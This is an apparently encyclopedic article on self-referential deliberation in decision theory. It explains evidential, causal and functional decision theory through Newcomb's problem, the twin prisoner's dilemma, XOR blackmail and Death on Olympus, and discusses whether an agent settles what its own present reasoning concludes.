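# Self-referential deliberation: should an agent settle what its own present reasoning concludes?

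## Choices, predictors and the two standard decision theories

Self-referential deliberation is reasoning about what to do in which the reasoner treats the conclusion of that same reasoning as part of the problem. It is part of decision theory, the study of how an agent (such as a person, a firm or a program) ought to choose when it cannot be sure of the consequences. People who deliberate mostly think about the world, such as whether it will rain or what another driver will do, but an agent can also ask what its current reasoning ought to conclude.

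"Which act is best?" and "What should I conclude?" usually have the same answer, as when someone is choosing a coat. The answers can differ when somebody has predicted how the agent will reason and already acted on the prediction, or when a second agent is working through the same reasoning elsewhere. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the late 1960s, and the two standard theories of rational choice imply opposite choices in them.

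### Expected utility

Both theories start from the same idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains with an umbrella. A walker must decide whether to carry one. Her credence in rain, meaning her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.6. She would most like to stay dry with her hands free, and she gives that outcome a utility of 10; utility is simply a number for how much she prefers an outcome. Staying dry but burdened with the umbrella gets 5, and getting wet gets 0. If she takes the umbrella she gets 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it she has a 0.6 chance of 0 and a 0.4 chance of 10, which averages out at 4. So she should take it. The average, with each outcome weighted by its probability, is the act's expected utility:

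EU(A) = the sum, over every possible outcome o, of P(o if A) × U(o)

Here A is an act, P(o if A) is the probability of the outcome o if the agent performs A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The agent should choose an act with the highest sum.

The walker example also illustrates three terms. Her *act* is the physical thing she does on one occasion, such as picking up the umbrella and going out this morning. Her *decision function* is the mathematical rule that maps her beliefs, aims and observations to a choice. Unlike an act, it has no date or place. Its *output* is the choice it returns for a given input. Suppose she now minds a soaking less, so the three utilities become 8, 4 and 2. Their ranking is unchanged, and her credence in rain is still 0.6. The rule now yields 4 for taking the umbrella and 4.4 for leaving it, so its output is to leave it. Another walker with the same beliefs and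 aims who follows the same rule gets the same output, much as two working calculators show the same number for the same sum.

A *policy* is a plan that assigns a choice to every observation the agent might make. If the walker will check the forecast before she leaves, "take the umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it" is a policy, and so is "take it regardless". With two possible forecasts and two acts, she has four policies, and each includes a choice for the forecast she doesn't hear.

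### What "if she does it" means

The umbrella case is easy because carrying an umbrella has no bearing on the rain. Often, though, an act does bear on what happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. He needs to consider the probability of passing *if* he studies, and the two standard theories interpret that "if" differently.

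Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the "if" as conditioning on the act, which means setting aside every possibility in which the agent does something else. The probability of an outcome given an act is then the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) treats the "if" as an intervention, or something close to one. To intervene on a variable is to set its value directly, cut it off from its usual causes, and recompute only the variables it affects.

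When air pressure drops, the mercury column in a barometer falls and a storm soon follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes this example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Someone who sees the column fall should expect a storm, because the fall is evidence of low pressure. Someone who forces the column down with a pump learns nothing about the weather, because the column's position is no longer evidence of the air pressure. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose notation most of this literature uses, writes the probability of a storm as P(storm | column low) in the first case and P(storm | do(column low)) in the second.

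The two readings can give conflicting advice about ordinary choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, who is deciding whether to eat a banana on her way to work. She sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect, and her credence that she has it today is 0.2. The deficiency makes her eat a banana with probability 0.9 and gives her a migraine with probability 0.9. Without it, each has a probability of 0.1. Bananas do not cause migraines. She values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20.

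If she conditions on eating a banana, her credence in the deficiency rises from 0.2 to about 0.69, which puts her credence in a migraine at about 0.65, compared with about 0.12 if she conditions on abstaining. The expected utilities are roughly −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining. If she instead treats her act as an intervention, she removes the arrow from the deficiency to the banana. Her credence in the deficiency then stays at 0.2, and the probability of a migraine is 0.26 whether or not she eats. Eating has an expected utility of −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, a difference equal to the value of the banana.

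Many philosophers think that abstaining is bad advice here, and they count the case as evidence against EDT. But if Cheryl believes that her choice this morning is an intervention, she should also believe that the deficiency is not causing it. Eating the banana is then no evidence of the deficiency, so the two probabilities are equal and the two theories give the same advice. Huw Price's defence of EDT may rest on a point like this.

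### The two formulas

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) write the two theories in a shared notation that makes their single difference easy to see.

EDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

CDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V | OBS = x, do(ACT = a))

V is the utility of the outcome and E is its expected value. OBS = x stands for what the agent has observed, ACT is the variable for her act, and the vertical bar means "given". An agent who follows EDT needs only her credences. An agent who follows CDT also needs a causal graph, a diagram of arrows from causes to effects, to tell which variables her act can affect. But EDT's formula gives no value for an act that the agent is certain she will not perform, because conditioning on an act involves dividing by its probability, which in this case is zero.

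Graphs are only one way of making CDT precise. Robert Stalnaker suggested in 1972 that an agent should replace the probability of S given A with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then S would obtain". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this idea in 1978 and distinguished two quantities that an agent might maximise. An act's "value" measures how welcome it is as a sign, and its "utility" measures how well it serves the agent's goals. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms later built versions without such conditionals, putting the causal information into the description of the possible states of the world. All these versions of CDT agree on the problems below.

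### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). Before she arrived, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if and only if the predictor expected her to take that box alone. Nothing she does now will change what the box contains. She knows all of this. Nozick supposed that the prediction is almost certainly right. Yudkowsky and Soares put the predictor's accuracy at 99%, and the figures below use that number.

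| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Take dollars as the measure of utility. An agent who follows EDT conditions on each act in turn. Given that she takes one box, the predictor very probably foresaw it, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.99:

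0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Given that she takes both, the box is full only if the predictor slipped up:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. (In their passage on EDT Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the larger figure. This is a slip, and they give $990,000 for the same sum a few pages later.)

An agent who follows CDT intervenes on her act instead. In her causal graph, arrows run from some earlier fact about her, such as her predisposition, to both her act and the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of the box. Intervening on the act removes the arrow into it and leaves everything upstream unchanged. The contents of the box are not downstream of the act, so they don't change either. The probability p that the box is full is therefore the same in both scenarios she compares.

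One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever the value of p, so it doesn't matter whether she thinks the box is almost certainly full or almost certainly empty. This is the calculation behind the dominance argument, which is that two-boxing pays more in each column of the table.

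If the follower of CDT can see that she is going to take both boxes, she should expect the predictor to have foreseen it, so p should be about 0.01. Her expected payoffs are then $10,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The follower of EDT also values two-boxing at $11,000, so the two agents disagree only about the value of one-boxing, which is $990,000 under EDT and $10,000 under CDT. Both camps accept that one-boxers mostly leave with a million dollars and two-boxers mostly with a thousand, but they differ on whether that counts against two-boxing.

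The theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. Suppose she is right 51% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Conditioning on the choice then gives an expected $510,000 for one box and $491,000 for both. Lewis (1979) worked out the threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. With these sums, the theories disagree once the agent puts the predictor's average reliability above 0.5005.

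### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The other case replaces the predictor with a psychological twin. The agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and must each cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. Each knows that the other reasons as she does, from the same considerations to the same conclusion, but neither choice causally influences the other.

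An agent who follows EDT notes that whichever option she chooses, her twin almost certainly chooses it too. Treating the match as certain, she compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, and cooperates. An agent who follows CDT holds fixed the probability that her twin cooperates and finds that, whatever it is, defecting brings $1,000 more. Her twin reasons the same way, so they both defect and get $1,000 each.

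These are the same four payoffs as in Newcomb's problem, and Lewis argued that the resemblance is no accident. He retold the prisoner's dilemma with boxes in place of prison terms. Each prisoner may take a visible thousand, and each gets a million if and only if the other prisoner does not take his thousand. The other prisoner thus replaces the predictor. The problem requires only that some process which tends to match the agent's choice determines whether she gets the million, and that she cannot affect this process. Nobody has to forecast her choice or hold any belief about it, and the process may run before, during or after her choice. One good way to build such a process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and see what the replica does. A like-minded fellow prisoner is such a replica, though usually a rough one.

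### Three questions an agent may ask

An agent in either case can follow CDT and ask which of her acts would have the best effects. Her act has no effect in her twin's room, so she defects, and she likewise takes both boxes. Or she can follow EDT and ask which act would be the best news, meaning the one she would be happiest to learn she had performed. She then cooperates with her twin and takes one box.

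Yudkowsky and Soares would have her ask instead which output of this very reasoning would be best. She is then settling what her decision function returns, and her own act is only one of the places where that output appears. Her twin computes the same function, so if her reasoning ends in "cooperate", her twin's does too. The predictor has worked from an accurate model of that function. The formula for Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, functional decision theory (FDT), differs from CDT's mainly in intervening on this output rather than on the physical act.

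Asking about the output leads to the same choice as asking about the news in the cases of the twins and the boxes, but not in every case. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion makes people both love smoking and develop cancer, a case built like Cheryl's bananas. Learning that one had smoked would be terrible news. But the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so on their account the chance of cancer would be the same if the reasoning reached the opposite conclusion, and an agent who asks about its output will smoke.

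## The view that an agent settles what its present reasoning concludes

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce their theory with the thoughts of an agent who cooperates in the twin prisoner's dilemma. She notes that she and her twin follow the same course of reasoning, "this one", so she has to work out how "this very course of reasoning should conclude". Both of them will act on whatever it concludes. She would do better if they both cooperated than if both defected, "so this course of reasoning hereby concludes *cooperate*".

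### The twin's argument step by step

In her first premise, she assumes that her twin is going through the same considerations she is going through now, wherever they lead. This is stronger than the claim that they are alike, since two people can share a temperament, or nearly always vote the same way, and still decide differently on a given occasion. "This one" refers to reasoning that is still under way, and neither of them knows yet how it will end.

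The premise leaves her fewer outcomes to compare. The payoff table has four cells, but she strikes out the two in which one twin cooperates and the other defects, because a single conclusion could not produce either of them. An agent who follows CDT keeps all four, because she holds her twin's choice fixed while she varies her own. Her argument for defecting depends on the cells that the cooperator strikes out. For example, "If my twin cooperates, I gain $1,000 by defecting" compares mutual cooperation with a case in which only she defects.

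The cooperator then supposes each conclusion in turn. She can work out what would follow from each without knowing which is true, so she does not need to know her conclusion in order to reach it. One of the suppositions will turn out false. If her decision function is a fixed piece of mathematics, the false supposition is also logically impossible, which makes that "what if" a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this drawback.

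The last step depends on the word "hereby". An employee who writes "I hereby resign" resigns by writing that sentence, and the cooperator's last line works the same way. A psychologist watching the twins could go through every earlier step and find that they would do better if their reasoning ended in cooperation, and the twins might still defect. But when the agent herself finds one conclusion better and stops there, that finding is her conclusion. She doesn't then treat it as new information and ask what to do about it. Any such second thought would be more of the same reasoning, and her twin would have it too.

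The argument extends to larger groups if their members reason alike. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten agents who must each decide whether to pay $1,000 to enter a voting booth, and each gets $1,000,000 if and only if all ten vote. If everyone knows that everyone follows CDT, nobody votes unless they already expect the other nine to. Ten followers of FDT all vote, because each sees that the others are reasoning about the same question in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the idea to one person over time. If someone who wants to get fit but hates the gym finds no relevant difference between today's decision and next week's, she should assume that skipping today means skipping next week too. The argument is weaker in these cases than for perfect twins, because real voters and real weeks differ in many ways.

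### Where the idea came from

Yudkowsky and Soares list several forerunners, the earliest of whom is the philosopher David Gauthier. His 1994 paper *Assure and Threaten* asks whether a rational agent will keep an assurance or carry out a threat if, when the time comes, she would gain by not doing so. Gauthier looked for the answer in whether the agent's way of deliberating makes her life go better, not only in what she would gain from the single act.

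In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) argued that agents can make genuine choices even in a deterministic universe. He treated the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem as closely related. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player cannot cause a like-minded partner to cooperate, but her own cooperation can entail the partner's. Drescher thought this was enough for her to treat her cooperation as a means to the partner's.

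Yudkowsky turned the idea into a rule for calculating. His 2009 forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* has a one-sentence version that begins: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The sentence goes on to include every other instance and simulation of that computation. The post also has a formula, by which the agent picks the action A that maximises

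the sum, over every outcome O, of U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe)

The box-arrow means "if the first were so, the second would be so", and "this computation" is the calculation that the formula describes. Yudkowsky also took the new step of giving the unknown result of a computation its own place in a causal graph, so that an agent could intervene on it as she would on any other variable. He claimed that a correct set-up would solve 95% of the problems of this kind that he had seen in the literature, but admitted that he could not yet say in general how to draw the graphs. He gave a longer treatment in *Timeless Decision Theory* in 2010.

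In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares gave the theory its present name, FDT, and a formula that differs only slightly from CDT's. They also connected it to a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. He proved that any agent whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, but he left open how she should imagine the outcomes of acts she might perform. FDT differs from CDT only on this point, so Yudkowsky and Soares consider it as much a theory of expected utility as its rivals.

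Soares and Levinstein (2017) presented FDT to philosophers at a workshop in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which the *Journal of Philosophy* later published as Levinstein and Soares (2020). They described FDT as a successor to timeless decision theory and a generalisation of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, and summarised it as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." They also introduced a test case, Death on Olympus, in which CDT's dominance argument rules out the option that leads to the best outcome.

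### The formula

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

- **a** is one of the choices open to the agent, and "argmax over a" picks the choice for which the rest of the expression is largest.
- **V**, **E** and **x** are, as in CDT's formula, the utility of the outcome, its expected value and what the agent has observed.
- **P** is her set of credences. It covers ordinary facts and also the results of calculations, so it includes a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with nearly all the probability on 7336.
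- **G** is a graph of what depends on what. CDT's graph has arrows only for causes, and this one also has arrows from a mathematical function to whatever computes it.
- **do( … = a)** is an intervention, as in CDT's formula, but on a different variable.

The expression FDT(P, G, x) occurs twice, with different meanings. On the left it is the choice that the calculation returns, and inside the brackets it names the variable that stands for that choice in the agent's model. Yudkowsky and Soares underline P, G and x inside the brackets to mark the difference, and they warn readers in a footnote not to confuse the two.

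An engineer might write L for the load on a bridge before she knows its value. She can try L = 10 and then L = 20 in her equations without changing the actual load. An agent who follows FDT likewise sets her variable first to "one box" and then to "both boxes". She chooses when she has compared the two results and the formula returns the better one. Setting the variable is neither a choice nor a prediction of what she will choose.

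The engineer's load, however, does not depend on her arithmetic, while the agent's comparison produces the value that her variable represents. The variable refers to the result of the calculation it appears in, much as "hereby" refers to the utterance it appears in. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this self-reference as harmless because the agent can name her output without knowing it, and programs can contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

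Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent cannot avoid counterpossibles by asking which decision function she would do best to have. She could go through a list of functions, work out how she would fare with each, and copy the best. But the predictor has modelled the function she really has, which is the one that goes through the list. To work out how she would fare with another function, she must imagine the predictor forecasting as if her real function gave that other function's answer. She is then again supposing that a fixed function returns something it does not.

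### Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky and Soares describe two agents, Carl, who follows CDT, and Fiona, who follows FDT. Each faces the two boxes and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Neither has observed anything relevant, so the observation term x can be left out of the formulas.

Carl intervenes on his act, which leaves the prediction and the contents of the opaque box unchanged. Fiona's graph has the output of her decision function where Carl's has a predisposition, and she intervenes on that output. This changes both her act and the prediction, which depend on the output, but the predictor's accuracy does not depend on it and stays at 99% in every case she imagines.

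| | Carl (CDT) | Fiona (FDT) |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sets by hand | His act | The output of her decision function |
| What the agent then recomputes | The payoff | Her act, the prediction, the contents of the box and the payoff |
| Chance of a full box if the setting is "one box" | p | 0.99 |
| Chance of a full box if the setting is "both boxes" | p | 0.01 |
| Expected value of "one box" | p × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
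| Expected value of "both boxes" | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $11,000 |

Fiona's calculation returns "one box". Her two figures match those of someone who follows EDT, but she gets them without asking how likely she is to choose either option, so she can evaluate a choice that she is certain she won't make. Yudkowsky and Soares also use the old distinction between types and tokens to describe how she differs from Carl. The word "the" is one type, and every printed "the" is a token of it. Carl intervenes on a token, his own act in this room, while Fiona intervenes on the type, which also has an instance in the predictor's model.

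Fiona thinks only that it would be foolish to imagine her choice changing while an accurate forecast of it stays the same, not that she is sending a signal into the past. A critic may object that nobody can control what a mathematical function returns. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Carl is in a similar position if the world is deterministic. Physics then allows him only one act, yet he imagines several and takes the best. If Fiona's reasoning is faulty because she imagines something impossible, so is his. The parallel is not exact, because a different act by Carl would contradict only the past and the laws of nature, whereas a different output from Fiona's function would contradict logic. But it shifts some of the burden of argument to causal theorists, who must now explain why the logical impossibility matters and the physical one doesn't.

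### The argument from utility

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from results. In Newcomb's problem, agents like Fiona nearly always get the million, while agents like Carl hardly ever do. They say any parent would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. It would be strange if parents had reason to keep the correct theory of rationality from their children.

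Followers of EDT get the million too, so the argument needs cases in which FDT also beats EDT. The smoking case was meant to be one, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it is badly confused, because it requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires. They rely more on a case they call XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not.

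An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying then proves that the house is sound. Yet payers and refusers have termites equally often. Payers get the letter only when the house is sound, and refusers get it only when it isn't. If the chance of termites is t, a policy of paying costs an extra (1 − t) × $1,000 on average and doesn't make termites any less likely. Fiona refuses, because in her graph her output affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites. Carl refuses too. Each of the older theories therefore does well in only one of these two problems, while FDT does well in both.

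Causal theorists have long explained one-boxers' winnings as a reward for irrationality. Gibbard and Harper, whom Yudkowsky quotes in *Timeless Decision Theory*, drew the moral that if someone predicts behaviour very well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrationality will be richly rewarded. On this view, the predictor is in effect offering a bribe. One-boxers are better off in the way that people would be if an eccentric paid them to believe something false, and nobody would conclude that the belief was reasonable.

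Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a decision theory can make its followers rich without being a good theory. They imagine a predictor who enriches exactly those people who follow "alphabetical decision theory" and always take the option that comes first in the alphabet. But alphabetical order gives terrible advice nearly everywhere else, so there is independent evidence against the theory. A causal theorist who dismisses one-boxers' wealth in the same way must assume that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. The predictor in Newcomb's problem also ignores how people decide, so a person who takes one box on a whim gets the million if the predictor foresaw the whim.

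Yudkowsky's argument from two contracts further challenges the causal theorist. Suppose that before the predictor makes her forecast, Carl can sign a binding contract to take one box, and that before any cancer develops, he can sign another not to smoke. He eagerly signs the first because it will cause the predictor to fill the box, but turns down the second because it would do nothing for his health. So by Carl's own standards, the predictor differs from the lesion in a way that matters to his decisions. He could still say that the difference matters only before the forecast is made.

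### Dominance and the mountain

Causal theorists can also appeal to dominance, arguing that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every way of imagining alternatives has its own version of dominance. Carl's version holds the prediction fixed when the choice changes, while Fiona's holds fixed the match between prediction and choice, so that two-boxing leaves the agent worse off. On this view, appealing to dominance restates the disagreement and cannot resolve it.

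Soares and Levinstein try to show that an agent who follows Carl's version does badly. In the case Death on Olympus, Death has predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. She can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to her. Dying on Olympus would let her talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

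| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent stays in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Agent climbs Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

In every column the climb is worth less than either city, so Carl will not climb. He picks a city, meets Death there and gets 0. Fiona knows that Death will be wherever her reasoning leads her, so she compares only the three cells in which they meet. Those are worth 0 for each city and 500 for the climb, so she climbs.

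The case avoids the distractions of a tempting sum of money and of a driver or blackmailer who complicates the ethics. But it has the same basic structure as Newcomb's problem, with a reliable forecast that the agent cannot causally affect. A philosopher who already accepts walking away from Newcomb's problem with $1,000 can accept this result on the same grounds.

### Fair and unfair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim that Fiona wins to *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They had found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. In an unfair problem, a mind reader could give a million dollars to everyone who follows EDT, or to everyone who would take both boxes if they ever faced Newcomb's problem, and Fiona would get nothing.

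Defining "fair" precisely is harder. Suppose someone owns a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl may win it. The game looks unfair to her, even though the punishment depends only on acts. Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no general, principled way to turn a game that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding game that is unfair to another.

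In 2009, a reader of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* pointed out a related gap. A contestant submits a program to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma among programs. The other players follow timeless decision theory (TDT) and know the submitted program's code, but don't know which opponent they face. Two players who cooperate get 5 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. If the submitted program follows CDT, each TDT player is equally likely to face it or another TDT player. Cooperating then gets a TDT player 2.5 on average, while defecting gets it 1, because other TDT players would defect too. So the TDT players cooperate, and the CDT program defects and gets 6. If the contestant had submitted a TDT program, it would have cooperated and received 5.

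Yudkowsky called this an interesting dilemma but replied that it falls outside the class of problems for which he had designed the theory. The other programs still cooperate if a CDT program defects, but they defect if a program of their own kind does. The same behaviour earns different payoffs depending on the algorithm behind it, so the problem is also unfair by the 2017 definition. The reply is consistent, but it means that the claim that FDT never loses does not cover players who know how their opponents reason and respond to it. Such players are much less contrived than a patron who rewards agents for choosing by alphabetical order.

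The definition also counts a reward for a *predicted* choice as a reward for behaviour. Fiona's defenders find this natural because the forecast matches the choice so closely. Carl's defenders will say that the agent's behaviour begins when she reaches for the boxes, and that by then some agents have a million dollars in front of them and others do not. So whether Newcomb's problem is fair depends on whether the agent has any influence over the forecast, which is what the two sides disagreed about originally.

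### A standard or a procedure

A formula for choosing well can be a *standard* that anyone can use to judge a choice, or a *procedure* to follow in making one. The distinction is familiar in moral philosophy, where a utilitarian may hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness and still advise people not to calculate happiness in daily life.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow a decision theory to serve either as a standard for acts or as a procedure for choosing them. They say that the formulas for EDT and CDT can be read as constraints on what an agent should think would happen if she acted, as advice about the model of the world she needs, or as an algorithm that a person could follow and a programmer could write. They illustrate FDT with agents who follow its formula exactly, but they add that nobody could do this with a realistic model of the world, because the calculation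 would be intractable. Soares and Levinstein come closer to treating FDT as a standard. They say in a footnote that it prescribes which act an agent should perform, not which algorithm she should have. On that reading, someone who takes one box out of habit has chosen correctly, even if she never had a thought containing "hereby".

The argument from utility has different force on the two readings. A philosopher who holds CDT as a standard can agree that anyone who expects to meet predictors should train herself to take one box, because the training will cause more favorable forecasts. She can still hold that taking one box is a mistake once the forecast has been made. For her, the one-boxers' wealth shows which disposition is worth acquiring, but not which choice is right.

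Yudkowsky and Soares find that position unattractive. They would reserve the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory endorses, and they doubt that a theory can be the best if it requires its followers to abandon it as soon as they can. They report that Joyce and another causal theorist, Simon Burgess, accept this consequence. In ethics, many philosophers think a correct standard may imply that people should not consult it, so the fact that CDT has this implication is a weaker objection to CDT as a standard than as a procedure.

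FDT has its own difficulty as a standard for everyone, because the variable in its formula stands for the output of FDT. If Carl is at the boxes, the predictor has modelled Carl's reasoning, and FDT's output affects neither his act nor the forecast. Read literally, the formula does not determine what Carl should do. Soares and Levinstein's wording avoids this problem because it refers to the output of whatever algorithm determines the agent's action. But a person's action may come from habit, mood and half-finished argument, and anyone judging it by this standard must first decide which function, if any, the person was computing.

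## Judging earlier reasoning and concluding the present reasoning

An agent who has written "this course of reasoning hereby concludes" can still look back at what she wrote. She may then confuse three similar-sounding questions: what did I conclude, what should I have concluded, and what should I conclude now?

An old custom in tournament chess illustrates the difference. When a long game ran over to the next day, the player whose turn it was wrote down her next move and sealed it in an envelope. Suppose she wakes up unsure what she wrote. What she concluded last night is a matter of fact, and she can settle it by remembering or by watching the arbiter open the envelope. Whether she *should* have concluded it is a judgment about finished reasoning. She, her coach or a stranger can make that judgment by whatever standard of good play they hold, and it will not change what she wrote. Then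 her opponent replies and she has to find another move. She can't remember or look up that move because she hasn't decided on it yet, so she can only answer the question by choosing.

### Why the question has no outside

Suppose an agent asks, halfway through her reasoning, what that reasoning ought to conclude. If her answer influences the conclusion, then asking and answering are part of the reasoning she was asking about. If it doesn't, she has judged some piece of reasoning but reached her actual conclusion another way. In either case, she cannot examine the reasoning from outside and then set its conclusion. A predictor modeling her must also include this step, since a model that omits it describes an agent who never asked the question.

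She can still ask the other two questions while she reasons. She may recall that she concluded "both boxes" last year and decide that she argued badly. The memory and the criticism are then premises of her present reasoning, as a weather report might be.

Wei Dai encountered this point when he first set out the ideas behind updateless decision theory. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), he asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string, X, that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must decide what to output. Dai notes in passing that the answer can't be "Run S", because the question is what S should be.

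As advice, "Run S" rules nothing out, like telling someone to conclude whatever she is going to conclude. It is true as a forecast, because the algorithm will reach its answer by running S, whatever that answer is. But it would be just as true of an algorithm that picks the first option alphabetically, or the worst one.

Dai asks instead what would follow if S, given X, returned Y rather than Z. Any program that calls S with input X would receive Y and continue from there, and so would any program that calls a different subroutine that always gives the same results as S. The algorithm should pick the output whose consequences it prefers. It also compares outputs without first discarding the possibilities that X rules out, which is a separate feature of Dai's theory. S makes this comparison when it runs, so "Run S" is harmless once Dai has specified S. A programmer designing S can ask what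 S should be, but once S is running it can only choose what to return.

### Supposing a conclusion and learning one

To compare outputs, the agent must suppose that her reasoning ends in various ways, without treating these suppositions as evidence about reasoning that has already ended. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). An agent can choose among actions A1, A2, A3 and so on, each worth the number in its name. After working out that A7 is worth 7, she considers A6, which is worth 6, and wrongly reasons: "Suppose I choose A6. I always choose the best action, and I know of one worth 7, so A6 must be worth at least 7."

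Her inference would be sound if she were learning about a choice already made. Someone who learns that a reliable maximiser compared the two actions and took A6 has good reason to think that A6 is at least as good as the other, because a finished conclusion is evidence of the reasons behind it. But an agent who is still choosing supposes that she takes A6 only to see what it would bring about, so she has to keep her estimate of its value unchanged.

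Yudkowsky's remedy is to have the agent intervene on her output, which cuts it off from the comparison that would have produced it. He thought this might also be needed to stop an infinite regress in which the formula models its own output in order to decide it. Two months later, in a comment on Hanson's *What Program Are You?* (2009), he was more cautious. He listed the problem as unsolved, said he had noticed it only after reading Drescher, and sketched two possible solutions. The agent could keep her inferences about other physical mechanisms separate from the logic of her own decision. Or she could give logical facts an order, with "A6 beats A7" upstream of "the output is A6", so that setting the output doesn't change the comparison.

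### A draft and a review

In this constructed version of Newcomb's problem, the payoffs are the usual ones and the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent first concludes that she should take only the opaque box, which is her draft. She then notices that the predictor has probably foreseen this conclusion, so the opaque box is probably full. She thinks again before choosing, which is her review, and she always acts on the review. Should the review overturn the draft?

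The answer depends on what the predictor modelled. If the predictor followed her reasoning to the end of the review, she faces the standard problem, and a review that ends in "both boxes" is worth only $11,000. If the predictor's model stopped at the draft, the draft has already earned her a box that is full with probability 0.99, and it stays that way however the review ends:

0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000

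| | Review ends in "one box" | Review ends in "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor modelled the whole process | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Predictor modelled only the draft | $990,000 | $991,000 |

If the predictor modelled only the draft, a follower of FDT takes both boxes in the review, as anyone else would. By then the draft is a past event that she remembers, and the contents of the box don't depend on her review. If she knows all this from the start, she should write "one box" in the draft and take both in the review. Her draft is then more like a message to the predictor than a decision about boxes.

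Usually she won't know whether the predictor modelled the whole process. Let q be her probability that it did. Taking one box is worth $990,000 in either case, and taking both is worth $991,000 − $980,000 × q. Taking both is better only if q is below 1/980, or about 0.1%. A predictor trying to forecast what people *do* has good reason to allow for second thoughts, so in the standard problem q should be close to 1.

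An agent who follows CDT reasons the same way in both rows of the table. If she has become 99% sure that the box is full, she keeps that probability fixed when she compares her options. She calculates an expected value of $991,000 for taking both boxes and $990,000 for taking one, so she takes both.

### The agent who is sure of herself

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this line of thought as a common objection to their theory, FDT. Fiona, who follows FDT, can foresee her own conclusion, so she is almost certain that she will take one box and 99% sure that the opaque box is full. The objection is that, on reflection, she should take the extra $1,000.

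Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Fiona won't take both boxes, because of how she imagines the alternative. She reasons that if she took both, her decision function would have to return "both boxes" on exactly the input it has now, and other things would then be different too, including the forecast. They compare this to Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians proved using results about elliptic curves. If the theorem were false, one would expect those curves to have different properties. In the scenario Fiona imagines, the box is probably empty, so she values taking both at $11,000 and leaves the $1,000 where it is. She is confident that the box is actually full, but she does not use that belief when she compares outputs.

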